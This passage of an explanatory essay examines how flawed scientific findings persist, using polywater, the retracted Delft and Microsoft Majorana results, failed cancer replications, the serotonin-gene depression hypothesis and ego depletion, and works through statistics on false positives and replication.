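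Deryagin conceded 11 years after Fedyakin's report, but only 19 months passed between Lippincott's 1969 paper and Rousseau's comparison of polywater with sweat. Polywater collapsed more slowly than some later claims, which took months, but much faster than Aβ\*56 or heart stem cells declined. It was cheap to make, so skeptics didn't depend on Deryagin for samples. Analytical chemists with no stake in polywater could answer the main question, which was what the tubes contained. The results were also public, unlike those of most failed searches for Aβ\*56. Supporters had no clinical trial results to cite while the chemistry remained in dispute.

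Rousseau later called polywater "pathological science," a term from the chemist Irving Langmuir, and said the most important sign of such science is that researchers avoid the experiment that could prove them wrong. Bauer objected in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct* that the research practices were hard to tell apart from those of revolutionary science. Rousseau's description fits Deryagin's habit of explaining away bad results, but it is unfair to Lippincott, who spent 1971 testing his own claim. Even Deryagin gave samples to outside analysts and eventually accepted his own group's evidence.

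The known costs are small compared with those of the heart stem cell program. ARPA gave Tyco $75,000, according to Slate, and Lippincott's contract was worth $103,340. Distillations puts the total in the millions of dollars but gives no breakdown. Some of this money helped find the error. Much of Lippincott's contract, for example, paid for studying what water and alcohol extract from glass.

*The Career Consequences of a Mistaken Research Project* (Diamond, 2009) found that scientists who wrote about polywater later received fewer citations than those who never had, a loss worth roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime. This was true of critics as well as supporters. The scientists who joined the dispute may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their citations, but if the subject itself caused the loss, the people who corrected the error were penalized along with those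 who made it. According to London South Bank University's account, the embarrassment probably also kept many young scientists away from research on the structure of water for several years.

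## What did the Majorana program lose when its key result was retracted?

The retraction removed the strongest evidence that anyone had made a Majorana zero mode, but it barely affected the theory or the experiments that followed. In 2018 physicists at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, with support from Microsoft, reported an electrical signal that seemed to show they had made one. They withdrew the paper three years later. Physicists can only infer a Majorana zero mode from electrical measurements, so they can't end the dispute the way chemists ended the one over polywater, by finding out what was in the tubes. In 2026 Microsoft and its critics were still arguing about whether the company had made any.

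### One electron state in two halves

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which easily lose it when disturbed. Majorana zero modes might prevent this by spreading the information over two places far apart. Quanta Magazine's *Major Quantum Computing Strategy Suffers Serious Setbacks* (2021) traces the idea to a model that the physicist Alexei Kitaev proposed in the early 2000s.

An electron state in a wire can be empty or full. Physicists can write it as two halves,

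c = (γ₁ + iγ₂) / 2

where c is the operator that removes an electron from the state, i is the square root of −1, and γ₁ and γ₂ describe the halves. Each half is its own antiparticle, like the hypothetical particle that Ettore Majorana proposed in 1937. In an ordinary wire both halves are in the same place, and the formula is only bookkeeping. In Kitaev's model, an unusual kind of superconductivity leaves one half at each end of the wire, at zero energy. These halves are the Majorana zero modes, and physicists call a wire in this condition topological.

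Whether the state is empty or full (its parity) then depends on both ends together, so noise at one end can't reveal or change it. The remaining energy difference between empty and full shrinks roughly as e^(−L/ξ), where L is the length of the wire and ξ is the distance over which each half spreads. If L is ten times ξ, this factor is about 0.00005. A stray electron from elsewhere in the device can still flip the parity.

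### Why physicists looked for 2e²/h

In two 2010 papers, theorists proposed making Majorana zero modes by combining a semiconductor nanowire with a superconductor and a magnetic field. Leo Kouwenhoven's group at Delft built such wires and tested them by sending electrons into one end through a thin barrier and measuring the conductance, the current per unit of voltage.

At low voltage an electron can enter a superconductor only as part of a pair. It takes a second electron with it, and a hole (a missing electron) travels back. A Majorana zero mode is an equal mixture of electron and hole, so in the ideal case this happens every time at zero voltage. Each arriving electron then transfers two charges instead of one, which doubles the conductance of a perfect single channel from e²/h to 2e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. In the simplest theory, at a temperature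 of absolute zero, the conductance at voltage V is

G(V) = (2e²/h) × Γ² / (Γ² + (eV)²)

where Γ measures how easily electrons cross the barrier. A larger Γ makes the peak wider, but Γ cancels out at V = 0, so the height stays at 2e²/h. The height should also survive small changes in the magnetic field and in the number of electrons in the wire. A graph of peak height against any of these settings should therefore have a flat stretch, or plateau, at 2e²/h.

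Kouwenhoven's group reported a conductance peak at zero voltage in 2012, but it was far lower than predicted, as were the peaks other groups found over the next five years. Heat could explain the difference. By 2017, reaching the predicted value would have been "a holy grail", according to *Nature paper "Quantized Majorana conductance" Report from independent experts*, which Delft later commissioned from Brouwer, Ensslin and two other physicists.

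Ordinary states can produce a very similar peak. Impurities and uneven electric fields can create a quantum dot, a small pocket near the barrier that traps electrons. Next to a superconductor, the dot can hold an Andreev bound state, whose energy may happen to fall to zero as the magnetic field rises. Both halves of this state are near the same end of the wire, so it offers no useful protection. The height of its peak varies with the settings and can pass through 2e²/h by coincidence.

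If the two halves are slightly apart, electrons from the barrier may reach only the nearer one, which can even produce a plateau close to 2e²/h. A measurement at one end can't show whether the other half is at the far end of the wire or just behind the first. *Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (2025) cites experimental work by Yu and colleagues in which non-Majorana states gave nearly quantized conductance.

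### What the 2018 plots left out

The 2018 *Nature* paper, with Hao Zhang as first author, reported conductance plateaus at 2e²/h. The team had made more than 60 devices, measured 11 extensively and found roughly the behavior it had hoped for in two.

Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, former members of Kouwenhoven's group and co-authors of the 2012 paper, couldn't reproduce the result in their own laboratories. They asked for the raw data in October 2019 and by December had found that it didn't match the published plots. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reanalyzed their data and rebuilt the apparatus to check its calibration. In their retraction note of March 2021, they admitted correcting two figures for sudden jumps in the data without saying so and mislabeling an axis in another. The new calibration moved the plateaus 8 percent above 2e²/h. Some points also fell outside the error bars over the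 full range of settings, and the researchers withdrew their claim to have seen quantized Majorana conductance.

The four experts found that selective reporting had done more damage than the corrections. Brouwer and colleagues compared the published graph of conductance against magnetic field with four other scans that also reached 2e²/h. In those scans, the conductance rose to a single maximum and then fell. Electrons trapped near a nanowire sometimes move, which abruptly changes the conditions inside it. One of these charge jumps had raised the conductance in the published scan back to 2e²/h after it began to fall, which made a peak look more like a plateau.

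Several jumps also stretched the plateau in another graph, which varied the voltage that controls the barrier. The authors had cut out one stretch of about 0.03 volts and closed the gap. The experts agreed that this cut made little difference, but thought the remaining jumps made the plateau look about twice as wide as it was. Another plot was meant to show that the peak's height stayed constant while its width changed, but the authors had included only points within a few percent of 2e²/h. They had also ended a graph exactly where the conductance crossed 2e²/h. In the omitted data, the conductance kept rising, to as much as 1.7 times that value.

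The search method made a misleading result likely. The team adjusted each promising device until its conductance was about 2e²/h and then looked nearby for flat stretches, so any plateau it found was bound to be at about that height. Unpublished scans contained an equally stable stretch at 1.25 times 2e²/h. The main sign of success was a number the team had tuned the device to produce. This weakens Kouwenhoven's comparison of the work to a moon shot, in which reaching the moon once is enough, because an astronaut has other ways of recognizing the moon.

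The calibration error accidentally tested this criticism. The team was unknowingly aiming at the wrong value and still found a convincing plateau there. The experts doubted that anyone would have chosen that plateau if the instruments had been calibrated correctly.

Brouwer and colleagues found no evidence of fabrication or intent and concluded that the authors had fooled themselves. Brouwer's group acknowledged that a full survey of the settings was almost impossible, because the devices changed while the team was measuring them. They also thought a careful reader could have spotted several of the problems in the published graphs.

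### Delft's inquiries

The university's integrity committee investigated twice. *Timeline retracted Majorana papers*, by QuTech, the Delft institute where the work took place, lists the outcomes. In June 2022, after advice from the national integrity body, the university's board ruled that Zhang and Kouwenhoven had been partly negligent and partly culpably negligent, but had not violated scientific integrity. The second inquiry concerned a 2017 *Nature* paper on nanowire devices, which the journal had retracted in April 2022. In November 2023, the board decided that Kouwenhoven was not at fault and that another, unnamed person had been negligent. Kouwenhoven returned to a Delft professorship in March 2024.

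QuTech also checked other Majorana papers from the group and released their data. It found errors in a few and says that one needed a correction, which left its conclusions intact. Frolov and Mourik (2024), in *Comment on "Ballistic Majorana Nanowire Devices"*, were more critical of a 2018 paper whose data QuTech had released. They argued that its devices did not meet the paper's own definition of "ballistic," meaning that electrons cross without scattering, and that quantum dots could explain the peaks it reported.

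### What relied on the paper

Very little of the program strictly relied on the 2018 paper. Kitaev's model, the 2010 proposals and the 2012 experiment predated it and didn't rely on it. Microsoft's later experiments used a different semiconductor and different measurements, so they didn't assume the Delft plateau was real. But claims that physicists had already found Majorana zero modes did depend on the paper. After the retraction, Quanta Magazine wrote that nobody had convincingly shown that even one existed.

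The paper may also have encouraged Microsoft to promise too much. Around the time it appeared, Todd Holmdahl, who then ran the company's quantum work, predicted a working topological qubit by the end of 2018 and a commercial quantum computer within five years. Microsoft opened a laboratory on the Delft campus in 2019. But the company was committed before the paper appeared. *Microsoft's Majorana Qubit* (Ivezic, 2026), an article by a technology consultant, reports that chief executive Satya Nadella held a "Majorana chip" on stage in September 2017 and compared the moment to the invention of the transistor.

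The program could survive the retraction because failed experiments hardly threatened it. Each nanowire has its own dimensions and defects, so when a device shows no plateau, the fault may lie in the device rather than the theory. This is Duhem's problem again, and here the excuse was often reasonable. But it meant that dozens of failures were only weak evidence against the theory, even though one apparent success could seem to confirm it.

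Some of the Delft researchers have changed their method. QuTech now pursues Majorana states in short chains of quantum dots built for the purpose, and *Nature* published a parity measurement on such a chain in 2026.

### The same signals without Majoranas

The plateau was one of several signals that physicists had treated as proof of exotic states. Frolov's group and its collaborators looked for four of these signals in devices where the exotic explanation could not apply. *"Smoking gun" signatures of topological milestones in trivial materials* (Frolov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described finding all four. The group posted it as a preprint in September 2023, and *Science* published a version in January 2026 after about two years of review.

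| Signal | Exotic interpretation | Ordinary explanation | Devices measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current without resistance that grows in a magnetic field | Electron pairs with parallel spins | Shifting resonances in the junction suppress the current at low field | 61 |
| A conductance plateau near 2e²/h | Majorana zero modes | Andreev bound states in an accidental quantum dot | 19 |
| Every second voltage step missing when microwaves strike a junction | Two Majorana zero modes merging | Uneven resistance hides some steps | 62 |
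| A repeating pattern that jumps by about a third of its period | Particles with a third of an electron's charge | One whole electron moves in a nearby trap | 27 |

The physicists found each pattern by tuning the devices and selecting from the results, and they published more of the data to show how unrepresentative each pattern was. In the plateau experiment, similar plateaus appeared above 2e²/h, where Majorana theory doesn't predict them. The plateau's height also depended on a correction for resistance outside the device. The team subtracted 15,795 ohms to bring the conductance close to 2e²/h, which corresponds to about 12,900 ohms. Subtracting 1,000 ohms less would have put the plateau about 7 percent too low.

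These were not direct replications, since the group often used different materials and wanted to reproduce the signal rather than the original procedure. They show that a single striking graph cannot rule out an ordinary cause, but not that every earlier sighting had one. The four projects covered 169 devices and about 17,500 datasets, and a team that wants a particular pattern has a good chance of finding it somewhere in that much data. *We cannot believe we overlooked these Majorana discoveries* (2022) had made the same point as a parody, announcing discoveries in its main text and admitting in its supplement that they came from extremely narrow data selection.

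A dispute over another *Science* paper ended less clearly. In 2020 Charlie Marcus's group at the University of Copenhagen, then also connected to Microsoft, reported signals consistent with Majorana zero modes in nanowires with a complete aluminum shell. Frolov and Mourik questioned the choice of data, and *Science* published an expression of concern in 2021. According to Scientific American's *Controversial Quantum-Computing Paper Gets a Hefty Correction* (2025), three outside physicists then examined data from 60 devices, of which the paper had used four. They found no misconduct and thought the missing data did not undermine the main conclusions, but said the group's selection had hidden how much the results varied.

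*Science* lifted its warning in 2025 and published a 20-page correction. Its editor Jake Yeston said there was no "clear, community-grounded view that it's obviously wrong." Frolov still wanted a retraction. No group had replicated the result, and physicists in Austria who studied similar wires traced Majorana-like signals to ordinary states. Marcus replied that the physicists in Austria had prepared their wires differently. He had offered wires to anyone who wanted to attempt a replication, but nobody had accepted.

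### Microsoft's topological gap protocol

Microsoft responded to the problem of false signals with the topological gap protocol, a set of measurements that software evaluates by fixed rules. It tests more than the Delft experiment did. A zero-voltage peak must appear at both ends of the wire, since each end should hold half of the state. Physicists also measure the nonlocal conductance by applying a voltage at one end and recording the current at the other. This provides information about the middle of the wire, where there should be an energy gap, a range of energies with no electron states. As the magnetic field rises, the gap should close and then reopen when the wire becomes topological.

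The fixed rules make it harder to choose a favorable graph afterward, but they don't eliminate false positives. *Reply to Antipov et al., Microsoft Quantum* (Legg, Hess and colleagues, 2023) describes a combination of ordinary effects that passes the test. At a physics conference in March 2025, Microsoft's Roman Lutchyn accepted that false positives occur but called their likelihood negligible (Rini, 2025, *Microsoft's Claim of a Topological Qubit Faces Tough Questions*).

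The chance that a pass is correct also depends on how common topological regions are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the protocol passes 90 percent of topological regions and 5 percent of ordinary ones. Two-thirds of passes would be correct if one region in ten were topological, but only about 15 percent would be if it were one in a hundred. Nobody has an independent way to count the topological regions in real wires.

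### Majorana 1 and the parity signal

In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it called the first chip powered by topological qubits. The accompanying *Nature* paper claimed only that the company could measure a nanowire's parity in a single attempt. The journal's editors noted that the results were not evidence of Majorana zero modes in the devices.

The measurement uses a quantum dot connected to both ends of the wire, which forms a loop. An electron can leave the dot by either end, and the two routes interfere. In the simplest model, the combined strength of the connection is

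t₁² + t₂² − 2P t₁t₂ sin φ

where t₁ and t₂ are the strengths of the two routes, φ depends on the magnetic flux through the loop, and P is +1 or −1 according to the parity. A change of parity reverses the last term, which changes the dot's response to a small alternating voltage. Microsoft saw this response, the quantum capacitance, jump between two values. The difference between them rose and fell with the flux in the predicted way.

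A qubit must also hold a combination of 0 and 1, which requires a second type of measurement, called X. Microsoft's quantum team leader, Chetan Nayak, presented X data at the March 2025 conference. He acknowledged that nobody could see the two values in the noisy curve by eye. Eun-Ah Kim of Cornell University was not convinced that the data showed a qubit, and Jason Alicea of Caltech wanted a much higher standard before anyone claimed a topological qubit.

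### Legg's critique and Microsoft's reply

Henry Legg of the University of St Andrews analyzed data that Microsoft had deposited but not presented in the 2025 paper. *Nature* received his critique, *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, in March 2025 and published it on June 24, 2026. Legg argued that the wires were disordered and seemed to have no clear gap where Microsoft had measured parity. Without a gap, he said, the jumping signal could have come from an ordinary quantum dot.

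Legg found that the verdict could change with the barrier setting. In one device, the region had a gap at the setting Microsoft presented but not at another. He also found two faults in the software. One part of the calculation compares readings at equal positive and negative voltages, but the code paired readings by their position in a list. In one device the list ran from −66.18 to +63.64 microvolts, so the paired voltages did not match. The plotting code also highlighted only the largest region that passed. After Legg corrected both faults, another device had larger passing regions that Microsoft had never tested for parity.

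This mattered because a reviewer had asked whether the measurement failed anywhere else. Microsoft replied that it had investigated the only passing region in the range it explored. Legg called this inaccurate, while Microsoft says the other passing regions lay outside that range. Either way, nobody checked whether the parity signal also appeared in those regions, as it should have if they were topological.

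In a reply printed with the critique, Microsoft said the software error changed the calculated gap by less than 5 microelectronvolts in more than 96 percent of the data points, and that the region it had used still passed the protocol. It mainly argued that the conclusions rested on the capacitance signal, which would have blurred away in a wire without a gap. It said the protocol had served "solely as a practical tuning tool." Microsoft's earlier rebuttal, *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025), had also cited direct measurements of low disorder.

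Microsoft is right that a software error does not refute the capacitance data. But a gap alone doesn't make a wire topological, because ordinary superconductors have gaps too. Microsoft also gives the protocol a larger role in *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* (2026), a preprint it released the same month, which describes the protocol as identifying the topological phase "with high fidelity." In the preprint, Microsoft acknowledges that its basic model fits a single low-energy state in either a topological or an ordinary wire. It argues that other false signals should be weak except at very finely tuned settings, but such settings misled the Delft team.

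Nayak also cited an evaluation by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had moved Microsoft into the final phase of a program to assess quantum computers. In *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*, he told Scientific American that independent experts had examined both public and proprietary results. Other physicists can't check the experts' judgment because some of the data is confidential. Ivezic says more than 50 evaluators judged whether the company's plan was credible enough to pursue, not whether Majorana zero modes exist.

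Not all independent opinion was hostile. Ivezic quotes Steven Simon of Oxford, who said when Microsoft announced Majorana 1 in February 2025 that he wouldn't bet his life on the company's interpretation, "but it looks pretty good."

### Majorana 2

The June 2026 preprint describes the technology behind Microsoft's next chip, Majorana 2. The team replaced the aluminum superconductor with lead, which has a larger energy gap. It reported that the wire's parity lasted about 20 seconds, compared with 1 to 12 milliseconds in the aluminum devices. The topological gap calculated by the protocol rose from about 30 to 70 microelectronvolts. Microsoft now aims for a practical quantum computer by 2029.

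The longer lifetime is an engineering gain if it holds up, but it is weak evidence for Majorana zero modes. Parity changes when stray particles enter the wire, and a better superconductor should also keep them away from an ordinary state. The preprint reports parity measurements on one wire of one device and no X measurement. Legg told Scientific American (*Microsoft's new quantum computer chip has a fundamental problem*) that an amazing result in one device may be a random artifact that never appears again.

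Research on the design continued in October 2026. *Measurement-induced enhancement of the X-parity lifetime in a Majorana tetron*, a preprint from that month, covers the type of parity missing from the June paper. In 2025, Javad Shabani of New York University had asked for a different experiment, in which researchers bring pairs of Majorana zero modes together and observe them merge. Ivezic's June 2026 list of missing evidence includes that experiment and a replication by a group unconnected to Microsoft.

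## Why do follow-up studies fail to expose a false foundation?

Most follow-up studies fail to expose a false finding because they never test it. Physicists who wanted to study Schön's devices had to build one first, so they soon learned that they couldn't. Biologists and psychologists can often skip replicating the original result and begin with an extension study. Such a study can fail for many reasons unrelated to the original finding, and it can succeed even when that finding is false.

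### Why the newer idea takes the blame

An extension study tests two claims together, the original finding and a new idea that assumes it. In the invented wheat example, a chemist who believes that strain B protects seedlings might test whether a certain sugar is responsible. If seedlings given the sugar survive drought better, the result seems to confirm both claims. If they don't, either claim could be wrong by Duhem's logic, but the chemist will probably decide that it was the wrong sugar, because the sugar was only a guess and published papers support the claim about strain B.

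The chemist is usually right to blame the sugar, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that strain B has a 95 percent chance of working and that, if it does, the sugar has a 30 percent chance of being responsible. The experiment detects a real effect 80 percent of the time and gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. If strain B works, the chance of a positive result is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

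If strain B does nothing, the chance of a positive result is 5 percent. A positive result raises the probability that strain B works from 95 to 99 percent, but a negative one lowers it only to 94 percent. A failed direct replication of the same quality would lower it to 80 percent. It would take about six failed extensions to lower it as much as one failed replication.

Evidence from failed extensions accumulates. If ten laboratories each tried a different sugar and all failed, the chance that strain B works should fall to 56 percent. But any of these failures that were published would be in papers about sugars, so a reader checking on strain B might never see them.

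### The 53 landmark cancer papers

Drug companies have a reason to check a finding before they build on it, because a false one can waste years of work. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) describes such checks at the biotechnology firm Amgen, where Begley had led cancer research. Over about ten years, Amgen's scientists tried to confirm published findings before pursuing them. They confirmed the findings of six (11 percent) of the 53 papers they classed as landmarks.

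When the scientists could not reproduce a result, they tried to contact the original authors. They exchanged materials and repeated experiments under the authors' direction, occasionally in the original laboratory. Some authors said the experiments they had published supported their hypothesis but did not represent all their data.

Amgen deliberately chose papers that described something completely new and expected some of them to fail, so its 11 percent figure is not an estimate of how much cancer research is true. It also tested the findings in additional experimental models and counted a finding as "non-reproduced" if it wasn't robust enough to support a drug program. An effect that was real in one cell line but absent from others could therefore count as a failure. A later project that repeated experiments from cancer papers published between 2010 and 2012 had somewhat better results.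 Medical Xpress (2021) reported that 54 percent of the findings failed to meet criteria the project had set in advance.

Begley and Ellis added that some of the papers that failed to replicate had "spawned an entire field, with hundreds of secondary publications." Those publications expanded on parts of the original observation but did not try to confirm or refute it. Some of the research also led to clinical trials, so patients probably volunteered for treatments that had little chance of working. Theirs is the most direct description of the problem by people who had checked the original experiments, but they named none of the 53 papers, so outsiders can't verify it or work out how many of the secondary publications depended on the original finding.

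Readers could not have used citation counts to tell which papers would fail replication. In the most prominent journals, the papers that Amgen could not confirm averaged 248 citations, against 231 for those it confirmed. In less prominent journals the averages were 169 and 13, but the 13 is an average of at most four papers, because Amgen confirmed only six in all.

### The serotonin transporter gene and depression

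The serotonin transporter is a protein that removes serotonin, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between nerve cells. Common antidepressants block this protein. In 1996 scientists reported that one stretch of its gene varies in length, and that the length affects how much of the protein cells make. The short version seemed a plausible cause of depression, but studies looking for a direct link gave inconsistent results.

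In 2003 researchers tried to explain the inconsistency by proposing that the short version of the gene might matter only for people under stress, which earlier studies hadn't measured. They tested this on 847 people from Dunedin, New Zealand, whom scientists had followed since early childhood. They counted stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26, such as losing a job or a home, and assessed depression at 26. Stress was more strongly associated with depression in people who had at least one short copy of the gene.

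It was a careful study. The researchers also asked people who knew the participants about their symptoms and found the same pattern. They checked that stress in a person's early twenties did not "predict" depression at 18, as it might have if the stressful events were only a sign of some other inherited tendency. They also warned against discussing clinical uses before anyone had replicated the result.

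But the most striking comparison relied on a small number of people. Among people with four or more stressful events, 33 percent of those with a short copy became depressed, against 17 percent of those without one. The group without a short copy contained 29 people, five of whom became depressed. Three more cases would have raised its rate to 28 percent. The agreement between several measures of depression was also weaker support than it seemed, because all of them came from the same people. If chance had put a few unusually resilient people in the smaller group, every measure would have shown less depression in that group.

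The paper gathered more than 8,000 citations by July 2018. Many researchers adopted its approach to look for interactions between other genes and other kinds of hardship. *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction* (Duncan and Keller, 2011) examined 103 psychiatric studies of this type from 2000 to 2009. Of the reports of new interactions, 96 percent were statistically significant, compared with only 27 percent of the replication attempts. The failed replications also had larger samples than the successful ones, the opposite of what a real effect should produce.

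Most of the studies were far too small, with a median sample of 345 people. Geneticists have since found variants that do affect depression, but detecting even the strongest signal found in one very large search would take about 34,100 people, roughly a hundred times as many.

Supporters responded to failures by refining the claim. Some proposed that the gene affected persistent depression but not single episodes, and others that it interacted with money troubles but not other kinds of stress. *Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, a letter replying to Duncan and Keller, argued that supposed risk variants often act as "plasticity" variants, which make people more sensitive to good surroundings as well as bad ones. Any of these ideas could be true, and researchers can test each one. But each also explained why an earlier study might have missed the effect,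 which gave researchers a reason to run another extension instead of going back to the original claim.

Two large studies did retest the original finding. The first pooled 31 datasets covering 38,802 people, with every research group running the same analysis. Two of the Dunedin researchers had called its plan biased in 2014, before the results were known. The study found no interaction under any of the definitions of stress or depression tested. Its organizers concluded that if the effect exists, it must be modest and limited to particular situations.

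The other, published in 2019 by a team that included Keller, tested the 18 genes that depression researchers had studied most. The serotonin transporter variant alone had featured in 38 percent of the studies the team found. The samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, and the team had preregistered its main analysis, meaning it recorded the plan before examining the results. It ran 32 tests on each of 16 variants for an interaction with hardship. None of these 512 tests was positive, although chance alone should have produced one or two positive results at the threshold the team used. Childhood abuse multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.66, and this figure was practically the same for every version of the serotonin transporter gene. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely connected with depression than other genes.

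Critics say such large studies measure depression and stress crudely, often by asking people to recall events from decades earlier. The concern is fair, because the Dunedin researchers had interviewed their participants repeatedly as they grew up. The 2019 team therefore simulated much worse data. Even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports had been random, the study would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for smaller studies to find. The gene may still matter in some narrow circumstance, but the broad claim that launched the field is very probably wrong.

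### How 200 studies of nothing yield 45 confirmations

So many positive reports may seem hard to explain if the effect was never there. But researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. If a study tests five independent outcomes and no effect exists, the chance that all five come out negative is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 percent. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

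1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6 percent

If laboratories ran 200 such studies, about 45 would have something positive to report. The number grows quickly with the number of outcomes.

| Independent outcomes per study | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected "confirmations" in 200 studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 45 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 80 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 128 |

An extension study gives researchers more freedom to test several outcomes. A direct replication has to use the original measure, but researchers asking a new question may not know which measure will show an effect. So they might record mood, sleep, anxiety and two kinds of memory, then repeat the analysis for men and women separately. This can be honest, but readers who see only the positive result can't tell how many other analyses the researchers ran.

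The figure of 45 assumes that the outcomes are independent. Mood and sleep usually vary together, so fewer studies will have a false positive, but a single study is more likely to have several, which looks like strong agreement. The figure also includes effects in both directions. If only effects in the predicted direction count, five outcomes give about 24 confirmations. But a field that accepts "plasticity" as well as "risk" can count effects in either direction as support.

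Real and imaginary effects leave different patterns in a complete set of results. If 200 studies each tested five independent outcomes for an effect that didn't exist, with a 5 percent false-positive rate, each outcome would come out positive about ten times, and about 45 studies would have at least one positive result. If the effect were real for one outcome and the studies could detect it 80 percent of the time, that outcome would be positive in about 160 of them. Even if only the 45 successful studies were published, a reader could notice that the positive outcome varied from paper to paper. But researchers may interpret this variation as a sign that the effect is complicated.

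Extensions can also succeed without a statistical accident. The chemist in the wheat example can measure the sugar accurately and be wrong only about what it does. A laboratory may also copy the original flaw along with the method, as the chemists who made polywater did.

### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea that people have a limited supply of self-control, and that using it on one task leaves less for the next. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the term in 1998. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual experiment. Half the participants begin with a task that demands self-control, such as naming the color a word is printed in when the word spells a different color. The others do an easier version. Everyone then takes a second test of self-control, and the first group is supposed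 to do worse.

Baumeister's group devised another first task, in which people cross out every *e* in a text until it becomes a habit. The depletion group then gets complicated rules about which *e*'s to leave alone, while the other group continues as before.

Psychologists tested the idea in hundreds of experiments. According to *Ego Depletion in Real-Time*, a widely cited analysis of 198 comparisons from 83 studies found an average effect of d = 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.57 to 0.67). The measure d is the difference between the average scores of the depleted group and the comparison group, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At 0.62, the average depleted person would do worse than about 73 percent of the comparison group.

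The narrow interval described only the studies that researchers had chosen to publish, though it made the effect look secure. Other psychologists reanalyzed the same data to see how the effect changed with study size, and they estimated that a very large study would probably find an effect close to zero. A further analysis included unpublished work and left out extension studies and experiments with unusual tasks. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that this analysis found a reliable effect for only one type of outcome, standardized test scores. A reliable effect on one of several outcomes is weak evidence for a resource that is supposed to govern all self-control.

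Even psychologists who rejected Baumeister's explanation of ego depletion took the effect for granted. In 2010 Job, Dweck and Walton reported that depletion affects only people who believe their willpower is limited. Their result became a well-known argument against the idea of a limited resource, but they still assumed that some people experienced depletion. Their first study had 60 participants, or about 30 for each version of the first task. With groups that small, a test would miss even an effect size of 0.62 about a third of the time, and a difference in the effect between two types of people is harder to detect than the effect itself. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake, who set out to replicate the study in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* (2023), described its statistical evidence as shaky.

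In 2016, 18 years after the original paper, Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis organized a direct test, a preregistered replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. Both had worked on the analysis that produced the published average effect of 0.62. *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* (Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski, 2019) describes the replication's effect as not distinguishable from zero. With more than 1,000 people in each group, a measured difference much above 0.1 would have been statistically significant, so the measured effect was no more than about a sixth of the published average.

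Baumeister and his collaborator Kathleen Vohs called the replication a "misguided effort." Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, gave a specific reason to doubt it. The laboratories had used a version of the letter task with complicated rules but without the first stage, in which people learn to cross out every *e*. Participants therefore had no habit to resist, so the task may not have drawn on their self-control.

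Dang's objection is reasonable as a criticism of one experiment, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier literature. The effect had impressed supporters because it appeared with so many different tasks. If it disappears when researchers drop one stage of a letter puzzle, either most of those tasks should not have worked or the effect is much narrower than a general supply of willpower would produce. Other tests without this fault also failed. Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016), in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, used one of the field's most popular first tasks, controlling attention while watching a video. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reported another failure in data from a separate multi-laboratory project.

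Vohs then led her own preregistered test in many laboratories, published in 2021. As a supporter of the theory, she could hardly be accused of choosing a task to make it fail. Her project did not produce convincing evidence for the effect either. Englert and Bertrams replied that the project provided no evidence for or against ego depletion. A very small effect, or one limited to certain tasks, could still exist. But if supporters consider two large preregistered projects uninformative, they need to say what result would count against the theory.

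### When an extension does test its foundation

Scientists have good reasons to prefer extensions to faithful replications. A faithful replication can reproduce an artifact, but a real effect should still appear when the material, measure or population changes. Scientists may also learn something new from an extension even if the original finding is already secure.

For example, hardly anyone designed the depression studies to find out whether stress contributes to depression, but nearly all of them measured the association. It appeared in the Dunedin study, consistently across the 31 sets of pooled data, and again in 2019 with rather crude questions about abuse and trauma. Researchers in different places, using different questionnaires, kept finding it while looking for something else, and nobody had to explain why it appeared in one kind of patient and not another.

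A follow-up result is good evidence for the foundation only if that result would have been unlikely had the foundation been false. Supporters of the serotonin hypothesis cited animal experiments. Mice missing one or both copies of the transporter gene reacted more fearfully to stress, and monkeys with a short version of the gene showed signs of altered serotonin activity if they had grown up in stressful conditions. These results made the hypothesis plausible, but they could be correct even if the human variant had no effect on depression. Disabling a gene in a mouse is a much bigger change than the difference between the short and long human versions.

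Choosing one outcome in advance makes a success more informative. With the invented numbers from the wheat example, a positive result on a single planned outcome is 5.5 times as likely if strain B works as if it does nothing. If the chemist tests five outcomes, of which the sugar could affect only one, and reports whichever is positive, the ratio falls to about 1.8. Three such successes would provide about as much evidence as one success on a planned outcome.

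Failures are harder to make informative, because researchers can always blame the new idea they were testing. The chemist can prevent this by adding a group of seedlings treated with strain B, next to the groups treated with the sugar and with nothing. If the strain B seedlings survive no better than the untreated ones, the sugar can't be the reason. This comparison would not catch every flaw, since pots that hold too much water could produce the same misleading result in this laboratory as in the original one. It also requires extra space and money, and the sample has to be large enough to show the original effect. But if the hundreds of secondary papers that Begley and Ellis described had each included a comparison like this, researchers would have run hundreds of replications as a by-product of their own experiments.

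## What happens to replications that fail?

Many failed replications never appear in a journal, and when one does, supporters of the original finding can say that the second laboratory did the experiment badly. Adding comparison groups to follow-up studies would therefore expose a false finding only if researchers reported their failed replications and others believed the results.

### Weber's bars and the experimenter's regress

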